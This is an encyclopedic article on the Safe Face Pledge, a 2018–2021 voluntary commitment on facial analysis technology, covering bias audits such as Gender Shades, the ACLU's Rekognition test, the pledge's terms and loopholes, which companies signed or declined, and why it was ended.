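# The Safe Face Pledge on facial analysis and why it was ended

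## Facial analysis in 2018 and the launch of the pledge

The Safe Face Pledge was a set of voluntary public promises about facial analysis technology, open to companies that develop or sell it. Two American organisations launched it on 11 December 2018 and ended it in February 2021. They were the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to expose bias in software, and the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, a think tank on privacy and surveillance law. Signatories accepted limits on lethal, police and secret government uses of their products, and agreed to test those products for bias. Three small companies signed at the launch, and the large vendors that the organisers approached declined.

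### From finding a face to naming a person

The Algorithmic Justice League's *Safe Face Pledge* uses the term "facial analysis technology", which is broader than the more familiar "facial recognition", and defines it as "any automated system that evaluates human faces or heads". Recognition, which establishes who somebody is, is one part of that. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) explained to a committee of the US House of Representatives why the broader definition matters. She cited a report in *The Intercept* that IBM had given New York's police tools for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. Police could use such tools to single people out by race, even though the tools don't identify anyone by name.

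*Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer for non-specialists by Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), sorts the tasks by the question each one answers.

*Face detection* determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. The software can miss a face or mark something that isn't one. One program did not detect Buolamwini's dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, and she founded the League after that experience.

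*Classification* puts a detected face into a category, such as male or female. (Researchers call it estimation when the result is a number, such as an age.) The software does not need to identify the person. Products sold as "emotion recognition" also perform classification, although Buolamwini and colleagues note that many of them recognise expressions as performed by paid actors and cannot detect what a person feels.

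*Verification* compares one face with one other: is the person holding this phone its owner?

*Identification* compares one unknown face with a stored collection of faces, the "gallery", and returns either a person from the gallery or no match. Police use it to search mugshots.

The last two tasks are facial recognition in the strict sense, and both depend on a similarity score. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) describes how an algorithm finds the face, scales and rotates it to a standard position, extracts features that it can express as numbers, and computes how similar two faces are. The result is a score, not a yes or no. Most police systems show the officer either the few highest-scoring photos or every photo above a certain score, so someone has to choose the cutoff. Because an identification search compares a face with every photo in the gallery, a larger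 gallery gives more chances for a stranger's photo to score above that cutoff.

### Police use before the pledge

*The Perpetual Line-Up*, the Georgetown Center's own study, is the background to the pledge's clauses on policing. Garvie and colleagues spent a year on it and sent public-records requests to more than 100 law enforcement agencies in the United States. Ninety gave a substantive answer. At least 52 agencies were using face recognition, or had used or acquired it in the past. The true number may be higher, because some large departments disclosed little and New York's refused the request outright.

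The study's best-known finding is that 117 million American adults, about half, had their photos in a network that police could search. Most didn't have to do anything suspicious to be included, because at least 26 states let law enforcement run or request searches of driver's licence and ID photos. At least one in four state and local police departments could run a search, through their own system or another agency's.

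Garvie and colleagues found few rules governing police use of face recognition. No state had passed a comprehensive law on it. Of the 52 agencies, four had a publicly available use policy, and one had obtained a legislature's approval for its policy. Nine said that they logged and audited their officers' searches, but only the Michigan State Police produced documents showing a working audit. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, ran about 8,000 searches a month on the faces of seven million drivers without requiring officers to have a reasonable suspicion. The sheriff told the researchers that his office did "not really" audit searches for misuse.

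Agencies gave accuracy no more attention, and only two had made their purchase conditional on accuracy tests or thresholds. An earlier study with an FBI co-author had suggested that the algorithms were less accurate on Black people, women and young people. Two major vendors admitted in interviews that they did not test for racial bias.

The authors did not want to end police use, which they thought was inevitable and credited with catching violent criminals. They asked Congress and the states to pass laws, and asked companies to test their systems for bias and publish results on public benchmarks. Both requests to companies reappeared in the pledge two years later.

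### The Gender Shades audit

The League contributed evidence about the products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. None of the three companies had reported in its documentation how well its classifier did on existing benchmarks.

Those benchmarks would have been a poor guide anyway. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two of them and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. So they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, populations with both very dark and very light skin. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and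 Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They ran the test in April and May 2017. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
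| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A vendor could have used its overall results to advertise accuracy of around 90%. Microsoft's product, the best of the three, misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied most. They found the same pattern. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women wrong and made no errors on the other South African portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, allowing that darker skin might go along with facial geometry or styles of presenting gender that the vendors' training data lacked.

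In her 2019 testimony, Buolamwini put the error rate for lighter-skinned men at no more than ".08%". That figure is too low by a factor of ten, since the highest rate in the paper is 0.8%, for Face++.

Gender Shades measured gender classification. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work, so people who quote the 34.7% as an error rate for "facial recognition" are misreading it. A follow-up audit covered Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition. In January 2019, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that classifying faces and matching them involve different technology and different training data. (He used "facial analysis" only for detection and classification, a narrower use than the pledge's.) He was right that nobody can read a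 matching error rate off a classification audit, but the audit still showed that companies were selling classifiers that failed one group of people far more often than another, and customers had no published figures showing the difference.

### The ACLU's test of Rekognition

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, published a test of facial identification. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for the face of every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. Rekognition matched 28 members to somebody else's arrest photo. The test cost $12.33. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018), an independent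 expert verified the results, and the set-up mirrored the way a sheriff's department in Oregon was using the product.

The software wrongly linked 28 of the 535 members of Congress, about 5%, to a stranger's arrest. Each search compared one face with 25,000 others, so the test involved more than 13 million comparisons, and the software was wrong in only about two per million. The difficulty with one-to-many search is that an error rate that seems negligible for a single comparison can still produce false matches for a noticeable share of the people searched, because each face is compared with so many others.

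Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The software mismatched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in twenty-five other members. This gap is consistent with the earlier research, but it is based on about eleven people and would be weak evidence alone.

Amazon objected to the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which Rekognition reports a match, which was 80% by default. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson told reporters that 80% was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. A day later Amazon recommended 99%. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, added that police used the software almost exclusively to narrow down possible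 matches before a human made the judgement. Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and reported that the misidentifications disappeared.

The ACLU replied that Amazon had moved from a threshold of 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* also cites a June 2017 blog post in which Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, explained how to search arrest photos with Rekognition, using a threshold of 85%.

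Amazon's objection is a good answer to any claim that Rekognition must produce such errors, since a higher threshold removes false matches, though it also misses some true ones. The objection is a much weaker defence of how Amazon was selling the product. The ACLU used the default settings, and Amazon's safeguard was a recommendation that a police department could ignore or never read. Five months later, the pledge addressed whether a vendor should answer for what its customers do with its product.

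### The launch on 11 December 2018

The launch release for the Safe Face Pledge is dated 11 December 2018, though some encyclopedia text ties the launch to the publication of Gender Shades that February. In *FLI Signs Safe Face Pledge*, Conn (2018) announced the same day that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, was supporting the pledge. According to Conn, Buolamwini, then a researcher at MIT, initiated and led the effort. MIT's Media Lab and its Center for Civic Media supported the project.

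In the release, the Algorithmic Justice League (2018) described a campaign to stop vendors from selling, and clients from buying, face software that could be used to kill or be otherwise abused. The League opened with a case from London that July, in which police stopped a Black man, demanded his ID and emptied his pockets in front of a crowd because software had misidentified him. It then cited Gender Shades and the ACLU's test as further evidence.

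The pledge's aims went beyond reducing error rates, because a system that made no mistakes would be even more effective for secret surveillance or targeting weapons. Buolamwini said in the release that even accurate technology could breach civil liberties. The pledge therefore had champions (supporters who were not vendors bound by it) from outside the debate on bias, including Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

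Laura Moy, the Georgetown Center's executive director, argued for going to the vendors. Her staff studied police use of the technology and too often found little accountability or transparency. She said the vendor is often best placed to know who is using its tools and for what, and to prevent harmful uses. Her argument fits the Center's experience in 2016, when it needed more than 100 records requests to find out which police departments had the technology.

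Neither organisation offered the pledge as a substitute for law. The Center had published model legislation with its 2016 study. Buolamwini had already called for federal regulation in the *New York Times* and at Federal Trade Commission hearings, and she did so again in the launch release. "Without bans on harmful use cases, regulation, and public oversight," she warned, the technology could easily become a weapon, a tool for secret government surveillance and a means of police abuse. Biometric Update's *Algorithmic Justice League calls on facial recognition companies to pledge ethics* noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also renewed his call for regulation that month and had added a call for companies to behave ethically voluntarily. On the pledge's website, Buolamwini described the pledge as "a start" and listed regulation among the things that would have to change.

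## What signatories promised and how it was to be checked

The Algorithmic Justice League divided the pledge's four commitments into eleven undertakings, each listing steps that a signatory agrees to take. The table summarizes these steps and groups them by the kind of duty they create.

| Commitment | What a signatory agrees to do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Human life, dignity and rights | Not sell or provide the technology for finding or identifying targets where lethal force may be used | Outright ban |
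| Human life, dignity and rights | Not knowingly sell a government products that are closed to public scrutiny | Conditional ban |
| Human life, dignity and rights | Not sell to law enforcement for criminal cases unless a legislature has publicly weighed the harms and authorised the use | Conditional ban |
| Human life, dignity and rights | Adopt "know your customer" procedures | Process |
| Harmful bias | Test its own products for bias and help independent researchers to test them | Process |
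| Harmful bias | Submit its products to outside benchmarks | Process |
| Transparency | Publish who buys the technology, how they use it, what safeguards exist and how it works | Publication |
| Transparency | Publish benchmark results and demographic information about training data | Publication |
| Business practices | Write the limits on lethal, secret and police use into its contracts | Process |
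| Business practices | Consult affected communities and outside experts | Process |
| Business practices | Publish a statement of compliance within six months | Publication |

Only three of the eleven commitments limit whom a vendor may sell to and for what purpose. The other eight concern how the vendor runs its business, and it could meet most of them without turning away any customers.

The headings are sometimes broader than the steps beneath them. Under one heading, a signatory agrees not to facilitate "secret and discriminatory government surveillance", but the limit on sales that follows deals only with secrecy. It would not bar sales to a government that openly used the software, under public inspection, to track an ethnic minority.

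### Four customers

Suppose that a signatory sells software for identifying people in camera footage, and that four customers place orders.

The pledge required a vendor to refuse an army unit that wanted to use its software to find people it planned to attack. The ban had no exceptions, so it applied even if a law authorised the operation, there was public oversight, or the software had a perfect accuracy record. It also applied when the unit hoped to capture its target alive, because it covered any operation in which lethal force "may be used or is contemplated". In the biography attached to her 2019 testimony, Buolamwini called the pledge the first agreement of its kind to prohibit lethal uses of the technology.

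If a city police force wanted to compare robbery footage with its mugshots and no state or federal statute authorised the use, a vendor that had signed the pledge had to refuse the sale until the city council had "explicitly and publicly considered all potential harms" and authorised the use by ordinance. Approving the purchase as a line in the police budget was not enough. Few forces could have met this condition when the pledge began, since Garvie and colleagues had found only one agency, the San Diego Association of Governments, whose policy had a legislature's approval. For most American police forces, the clause therefore worked as a moratorium on sales until lawmakers acted. In a statement on the Algorithmic Justice League's site, Cathy O'Neil, a writer on algorithms and one of the pledge's champions, similarly called for a ban on uses that threaten life or liberty until the public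 had debated them.

The ban on lethal uses makes the police order harder to judge. American police carry guns, so lethal force "may be used" in almost any arrest. If the ban covered all those arrests, the clause on police sales would permit nothing, which suggests that the organisers had a narrower class of operations in mind. But they did not define it, so a vendor supplying a heavily armed raid team would have to decide for itself whether the ban applied.

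Vendors that signed the Safe Face Pledge had to refuse to sell to a government agency that would buy only if the contract stayed secret and nobody outside could inspect the system. This applied whatever the agency wanted the software for, and it covered every part of government, including welfare offices and intelligence services.

Finally, a shop might want to buy software that recognises people it suspects of stealing. The pledge does not prohibit the sale. The vendor would still have to test the software for bias and disclose that it sells to retailers, but the rules on secrecy and legislative approval apply only to government buyers, and the shop could use the software without its customers' knowledge or consent.

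Private uses can do serious harm. Buolamwini told Congress about Ousmane Bah, an 18-year-old who sued Apple for a billion dollars, alleging that the company had misidentified him as a thief in its stores. She also described 134 tenants in Brooklyn who were fighting their landlord's plan for a face recognition entry system. A signatory could have sold to that landlord without breaking the pledge. Companies had other voluntary guidance for private uses, such as *Privacy Best Practices Recommendations for Commercial Use of Facial Recognition* from the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. But that document offered only a "general roadmap", on the ground that detailed rules were impractical for such varied uses, and it exempted analysis that does not identify anyone.

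### Qualifiers and gaps

Several phrases in the pledge make its duties easier to meet. The limit on secret government use covers only a vendor that "knowingly" sells such products, so a vendor that asked no questions might escape it. The "know your customer" undertaking narrows that loophole. Under it, the vendor accepts some responsibility for how customers use its products and agrees to adopt procedures to ensure, "as best you can", that nobody uses them for secret government surveillance. How much effort that requires is unclear. A small company could reasonably do less than a large one, but a large company could also do very little and claim to have met the standard.

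The stated purpose of those checks is also limited to catching secret government surveillance, and the text does not extend them to lethal uses or to police use without legislation. The pledge also sets no minimum confidence score for matches, the subject of Amazon's dispute with the ACLU, so a signatory could ship a product with a low default threshold and leave police to change it.

A signatory agrees to look for bias and mitigate it, but the pledge sets no maximum error rate and no limit on the gap between groups. Its commitments on benchmarks apply "where available". In the United States, the obvious benchmark was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests face matching, so a company selling emotion recognition might have had nothing to enter. Buolamwini also had doubts about NIST's testing. She asked Congress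 to make NIST publish the demographic make-up of its datasets and report results for combinations of characteristics. Gender Shades had exposed the errors on darker-skinned women with this kind of breakdown.

Buolamwini also objected to the sources of NIST's photos, which included mugshots, visa photos and images of sexually exploited children, none of them given with consent. A vendor could therefore keep its promise on benchmarks by using a test that, in her view, violated people's privacy. *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of auditing this technology, warns more generally that auditors who pursue representation blindly can exploit the marginalised groups they want to include, and that a badly run audit can create a false sense of progress. The pledge has no rules on how vendors should obtain photos of faces for testing.

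Immigration enforcement is probably the largest gap in the restrictions on government sales. The clause on policing first recognises the public's right to control how law enforcement, "including immigration agencies", uses the technology. But the limit that follows covers only sales "for purposes of enforcing criminal law". Deportation in the United States is a civil process, although some immigration offences are crimes. Read literally, the clause would let a vendor sell an immigration agency software for finding people to deport, without any vote by a legislature, if the product was open to public scrutiny. The organisers may well have intended otherwise, since they named those agencies, but the wording would favour a company that wanted to make the sale.

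The pledge also has a smaller gap around free trials. The ban on lethal uses covers "selling or providing" the technology, while the limits on secret use and police use cover only selling. A vendor could argue that lending its software to a police department for six months was not a sale.

### Whether less bias means better surveillance

A more basic objection to the commitment on bias is that correcting bias also makes the software better at surveillance. A system that often fails to recognise dark-skinned people will also often fail to find the ones a government is hunting, so a vendor that fixes the problem makes the government's search easier.

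Zimbabwe's agreement with the Chinese company CloudWalk illustrates the worry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Exporting Repression* says Beijing presented the deal as benefiting both countries, with Chinese companies gaining a way to train their algorithms. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* reports that CloudWalk was to supply infrastructure and get access to voters' faces. It also cites a warning from the non-profit Global Voices that the authorities could use the database to identify dissidents. More varied training data is a standard remedy for bias, but here the data would come from people who have good reason to fear how it would be used.

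The deal is better evidence of a motive than of harm already done. In 2018, Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reported that the company was still waiting for the government's database and was training on faces it had collected itself. Four years later, Biometric Update reported that CloudWalk was only getting closer to a database of all registered voters.

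Buolamwini acknowledged at the launch that accuracy does not prevent abuse. Her statement on the Algorithmic Justice League's site distinguishes "algorithmic fairness", which lower error rates can approximate, from "algorithmic justice", which also depends on who deploys the technology and under what oversight. The pledge makes the same distinction. A signatory that improves its software under the commitment on bias must still refuse the army unit and the secretive agency, and the police force still needs an ordinance.

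Leaving face recognition software inaccurate would be a poor way to protect people, because its errors also do harm. Buolamwini's testimony cites South Wales Police, whose face recognition system had a reported false-positive rate of 91%. The force stored the faces of more than 2,400 people whom the system had wrongly identified.

The limits on use therefore answer the objection only for sales by signatories. A company that never signed could read the published research on bias, improve its product and sell it to anyone. The clause on policing also relies on the legislature. A parliament under an authoritarian government could satisfy the wording by holding a public debate and passing a statute. The vendor would then have to judge whether the debate was genuine.

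### Who would check

The organisers told companies wishing to join that "a formal agreement will be sent to solidify commitment". Each signatory then had six months to publish a statement detailing how it complied. A company that signed on the day of the launch would have had to publish its statement by 11 June 2019.

The remaining safeguard was in the vendor's contracts. A signatory agreed to update its terms of service and its agreements with customers and partners to reflect the limits on lethal, secret and police use. Customers would have to comply, and to stop using the technology if anyone discovered that they had not. This is the strongest of the three safeguards, because a contract legally binds the customer and a vendor that runs its software in the cloud can cut off access. But someone has to discover the breach first, and then the vendor has to enforce the contract, even though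 it loses a paying customer by doing so.

Checks on the vendor were weaker. The published text names no auditor, sets no penalty and contains no procedure for expelling a signatory. The formal agreement may have added some of these, but outsiders had only the published text to judge a company by. They would also have depended on the company for most of their information, since each signatory wrote its own compliance statement. The exception was the promise to support independent research on bias, which could produce findings the vendor did not control. An outside researcher can run photos through a classifier and count the errors, but has no similar way to find out that a vendor has sold to a secretive agency.

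Ethan Zuckerman, who directed MIT's Center for Civic Media and supported the pledge, wrote in a statement on the Algorithmic Justice League's site that "we, as consumers" should hold corporations responsible for honouring such pledges. But most people whose faces these systems analyse are not the vendor's customers, so they cannot pressure it by refusing to buy.

### Broken promises and consumer law

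A company that broke the pledge might still have faced legal trouble in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) restated its test for deception, under which a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and must be material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide. The FTC's 1983 statement on deception lists failure to perform promised services as an example.

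The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC can act against companies that break voluntary pledges. The commentary concerns promises that seven AI companies made at the White House in 2023. The FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes on transfers of European data, and others that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own principles. The FTC judges the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting is only a partial defence. State authorities have almost identical powers. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

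In January 2025, the FTC also finalised an order against IntelliVision, a facial recognition vendor that had advertised its software as having no gender or racial bias. The commission alleged that the company lacked evidence for this, and the order forbids such claims without competent and reliable testing. A signatory that published false benchmark results would be in a similar position. A promise not to sell to certain customers is a different kind of statement, because it does not describe how well a product works.

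A regulator would have to show that such a promise mattered to consumers. Yoti, a British digital identity company that signed the pledge, supplied some evidence of this when its founder called the pledge "an important way for us to explain to individuals" that Yoti protects their privacy. If a company uses the pledge to reassure people who are deciding whether to install its app, a secret sale to the police seems likely to change their minds. The argument is much harder to make about a vendor that sells only to governments, because the buyer knows what it is buying and the people under surveillance didn't rely on the promise to decide anything.

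Proof is another obstacle. Anyone could see that a company had missed its six-month deadline, but few consumers would have chosen a product because of it. They would be more likely to care about secret sales, which are far harder to discover.

The First Amendment also limits the FTC's power over deception. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues in comments on a different FTC proposal that this power has traditionally covered commercial speech, which does no more than propose a transaction. A vendor could describe its signature as a statement of ethical belief, which has stronger constitutional protection. That defence would be weaker for a company that had put the pledge in its marketing. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the same proposal, accepts that a material promise likely to mislead reasonable consumers can create liability. Holland & Knight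 (2026), a law firm, describes federal policy as limiting enforcement theories that might impede AI innovation while preserving the FTC's authority over deceptive commercial practices.

Buolamwini saw consumer law as a way to enforce the pledge's priorities. She told Congress in 2019 that the FTC and state attorneys general should judge vendors' failures under existing rules on unfair and deceptive practices. To prove deception, though, a regulator must show a misleading statement or omission. Signing the pledge created a risk that vendors could avoid by declining, because regulators could compare a signatory's public promises with its conduct.

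## Who signed, who declined and how the pledge ended

In the launch release, the Algorithmic Justice League announced that three companies, Robbie.AI, Yoti and Simprints, had "confirmed that they will sign". The pledge's website describes three "Launch Signatories" in terms that match those companies and lists no later signatories.

### What the three companies sold

Yoti described two products for shops that sell age-restricted goods. One estimates a customer's age from a photo taken at the self-checkout and then deletes the photo. The other is an app that customers set up by matching their face to an identity document. At the till they scan a code, take a photo of themselves and share only their age.

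Yoti made its money by charging organisations and governments for checks, so the pledge's rules on government sales applied to it. But those rules were aimed at secret uses and unauthorised policing, and a shopper who takes her own photo at a till knows she is being checked. Yoti could therefore have gone on selling everything it described. On signing, Yoti said the pledge would help it "remain true to our principles", which presents the pledge as confirming how the company already worked. Robin Tombs, its founder and chief executive, added that Yoti could not see what individuals did in their daily lives or sell their data.

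Simprints was a social enterprise that, according to the Algorithmic Justice League, built biometric technology for global development in countries across Africa and South Asia. The commitment on bias probably mattered more to such a company than the bans did. Gender Shades had found the highest error rates on darker-skinned women, and a development programme that fails to recognise the people it serves may turn them away. Under the pledge, Simprints could still have sold to a government running a welfare scheme if the government let the public inspect the system.

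Robbie.AI may have given up the most. The League describes it as a "deep learning company" (the technique behind most modern image recognition) that analysed faces in real time "in natural settings", meaning ordinary surroundings rather than posed photographs. Police surveillance cameras need software that can do this. Robbie.AI may not have had or wanted police customers, though, and the League's description mentions none.

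So the three companies probably lost little existing business to the bans. They had to do more to meet the commitments on testing and disclosure. The League's list describes each company in one sentence and includes no compliance statements. The pledge let companies publish those statements anywhere, so their absence from the list isn't evidence that any company missed the six-month deadline.

### Signatories and champions

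The list of champions is much longer, with sixteen entries. They include the racial justice groups Data for Black Lives and PolicyLink, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, and the two organisers. Lucas Mason-Brown of Data for Black Lives credited the technology with helping to diagnose illness and find missing people, and Walsh credited it with helping to prevent child trafficking, but both objected to its use against minorities.

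The lists of signatories and champions are easy to confuse. Conn announced that the Future of Life Institute had "signed" the pledge, and also called individual researchers signatories. But the institute neither develops nor uses facial analysis technology, and the League lists it as a champion. Combining the lists gives a respectable total but almost no indication of how many vendors accepted limits on their business.

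The pledge's supporters could only urge vendors to join. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who taught civic media at MIT, wrote that companies wanting to "take the high road" should sign as soon as possible. Noel Sharkey said, "This pledge is not an option. It is a must".

### The vendors that stayed out

The launch release urged eight companies by name to sign: NEC, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Megvii and Axon. NEC is a Japanese electronics company with a large face recognition business, and Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police. None of the eight is on the League's list of signatories.

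In May 2019, Buolamwini testified to Congress that "very few vendors" had signed. She said the organisers had directly approached many prominent vendors, which had "ultimately declined to sign". She did not give their reasons or name them, so her account establishes that prominent vendors refused, but not that each of the eight was approached privately and declined.

Lost sales are the obvious explanation, though this is an inference. The same testimony describes business that the pledge could have put at risk. Amazon was supplying police and had allegedly sold its software to the FBI. IBM had reportedly sold face recognition to the government of the Philippines. Microsoft had won a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with HoloLens headsets, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view. The headsets alone would not have broken the pledge, which covered only facial analysis, but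 Buolamwini warned that Microsoft could add its facial recognition to them to make soldiers more lethal. Buolamwini (2023) adds in her memoir, *Unmasking AI*, that Amazon and Microsoft were both competing for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in early 2019.

Government contracts explain less in Facebook's case. In her testimony, Buolamwini criticised the company for enrolling all its users in face recognition in 2011 without asking them, and for seeking a patent on technology for shops to judge customers' trustworthiness from their social media activity. The pledge banned neither practice. If Facebook did decline, the duty to publish how its systems worked and whose faces they were trained on may have deterred it more than the limits on sales.

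Several large vendors made changes without signing. IBM repeated the Gender Shades test on its own product and released a new model within weeks of the paper's publication. By IBM's measurement, accuracy on darker-skinned women rose from 65.3% to 96.5%. The League later measured 88.5%, and Buolamwini attributes the difference to the confidence threshold IBM chose. That eight-point gap is a good argument for the independent testing that the pledge required. Google stopped using gendered labels in its commercial image software after Buolamwini released a video in which the software labelled the abolitionist Sojourner Truth a "gentleman".

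Microsoft's public statements came closest to the pledge. On 6 December 2018, five days before the launch, its president, Brad Smith, published a post, which Buolamwini quoted to Congress, on the risks of facial recognition. He warned of biased and possibly illegal decisions, intrusions on privacy, and mass surveillance by governments that could encroach on democratic freedoms, all of which also worried the pledge's organisers. Microsoft later submitted its software to the large study of demographic differences that NIST published in December 2019, the kind of benchmarking the pledge asked for.

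Amazon did not take part in that study. It had disputed the League's follow-up audit in January 2019, and 75 researchers, including a former principal AI scientist at Amazon, signed a letter defending the audit. Soon afterwards Amazon announced it would help the US National Science Foundation fund research on fairness in AI. Jimmy Gomez, a congressman whom Rekognition had matched to a mugshot in the ACLU's test, said at the May 2019 hearing that he had met with Amazon's representatives nine times and that his concerns "only grow".

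IBM could improve a classifier, and Amazon could pay for research, without giving up a customer or letting outsiders write the terms. Signing the pledge would have required both concessions. This supports the view that the limits on buyers were the main obstacle, but the evidence is circumstantial without the companies' own explanations.

### The withdrawals of June 2020

Three of the eight changed their policies within four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis. Kade Crockford, who directs the technology programme of the ACLU of Massachusetts, recounts the sequence. On 8 June, IBM said it would stop making and selling face recognition systems altogether. On 10 June, Amazon announced that it would not sell Rekognition to police departments for one year. On 11 June, Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US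 police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it.

The League renewed its call for signatures after IBM's announcement. VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft?* reports that the League urged Amazon and Microsoft to follow IBM's lead in not equipping police, and urged facial recognition companies to sign the pledge. The League also asked major technology companies to commit $1 million to racial justice organisations in the field, such as Data for Black Lives. Amazon and Microsoft then announced terms of their own.

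The table compares those terms with the pledge's limits on sales.

| | Buyers refused | How long | What would reopen police sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Face Pledge | Police without legislative approval, government agencies that avoid public scrutiny, and anyone seeking targets for lethal force | No end date | A statute or local ordinance, after public consideration of the harms |
| IBM | Everyone | No end date | Nothing, since IBM was leaving the business |
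| Amazon | Police departments | One year at first | The end of the year, with or without a law |
| Microsoft | US police departments | Until the condition is met | A national law grounded in human rights |

IBM's promise restricted sales more than the pledge, which would have let IBM keep selling to shops, landlords and any police force authorized by an ordinance to use the technology. Crockford called IBM's promise the most impressive of the three.

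Microsoft's promise was stricter than the pledge in one respect and looser in others. A signatory could sell face recognition to a city's police if the city council had authorised its use after a full public debate, while Microsoft would still have to refuse. But the promise covered only police departments in the United States, so Microsoft could still have sold to police in London, or to armies and intelligence agencies. Microsoft would also have to decide whether a new law was sufficiently "grounded in human rights", much as a signatory would have to judge whether a legislature had really considered the harms.

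Amazon made the weakest promise, which was to pause sales to police for a year. It said it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but it could have resumed sales afterwards even if Congress had not acted, including to police who had no authorisation from anyone. The promise also did not stop armies and secretive agencies from buying.

Some critics dismissed Amazon's moratorium at the time as "nothing more than a public relations stunt", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2021). Buolamwini welcomed IBM's example but told Consumer Reports that "we cannot rely on self-regulation" and repeated her call for a federal moratorium on all government use.

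Amazon and Microsoft had both pointed to future legislation, which companies can try to influence. In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini writes that a steady stream of lobbyists visited lawmakers after the May 2019 hearing. She heard this from colleagues in Washington and names no company, so her account doesn't show what Amazon or Microsoft was asking for. She also writes that the League and the Georgetown Center lacked the staff and money to keep up with the lobbyists.

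Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to end on 10 June 2021. In May the company extended it indefinitely, though it could still lift it at any time. The ACLU welcomed the extension but asked the Biden administration and state legislatures to end police use of facial recognition entirely, "regardless which company is selling it". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted Amazon to also end police partnerships with Ring, its home camera business.

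In a 2023 interview with The Markup, *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, Buolamwini said that all the US companies her team had audited had stepped back from selling facial recognition to police "in varying capacities" since the publication of Gender Shades and the follow-up audit. She also mentioned restrictions on police use in more than half a dozen cities.

### The end of the pledge

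The Algorithmic Justice League and the Georgetown Center ended the pledge in February 2021, a little over two years after its launch and three months before Amazon extended its moratorium. The League's *Policy Makers Briefings*, a list of its testimony and public letters, includes their joint announcement of the "sunset", as they called it. The pledge's site gives the month but no reason.

Several explanations fit the surrounding events, but all are inferences. The simplest is that too few companies signed. Buolamwini acknowledged this problem in public testimony in May 2019, and the site lists no signatories beyond the original three. But the organisers kept the pledge open for another 21 months, so low take-up alone doesn't explain why they ended it when they did.

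The withdrawals of June 2020 might explain when the pledge ended, since the League had less to gain from the signatures of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft once they had announced their own limits on police sales. But the League was still asking for signatures that week, after IBM had already left the business. Amazon's moratorium also had only four months left in February 2021, so a lasting commitment from a vendor would still have been valuable.

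A shift towards legislation may also explain why the pledge ended, though the organisers had wanted laws from the start. In May 2019 Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use, citing the vendors' refusals to sign. San Francisco had banned police use eight days before she testified. For almost two years, the League pursued both laws and signatures. It may have concluded that laws were the better use of its time, particularly as the refusals had become an argument for passing them. In *Unmasking AI*, published two years after the pledge ended, Buolamwini calls reliance on the industry's goodwill neither responsible nor reliable. This is consistent with a shift towards legislation but does not show that it was the reason in 2021.

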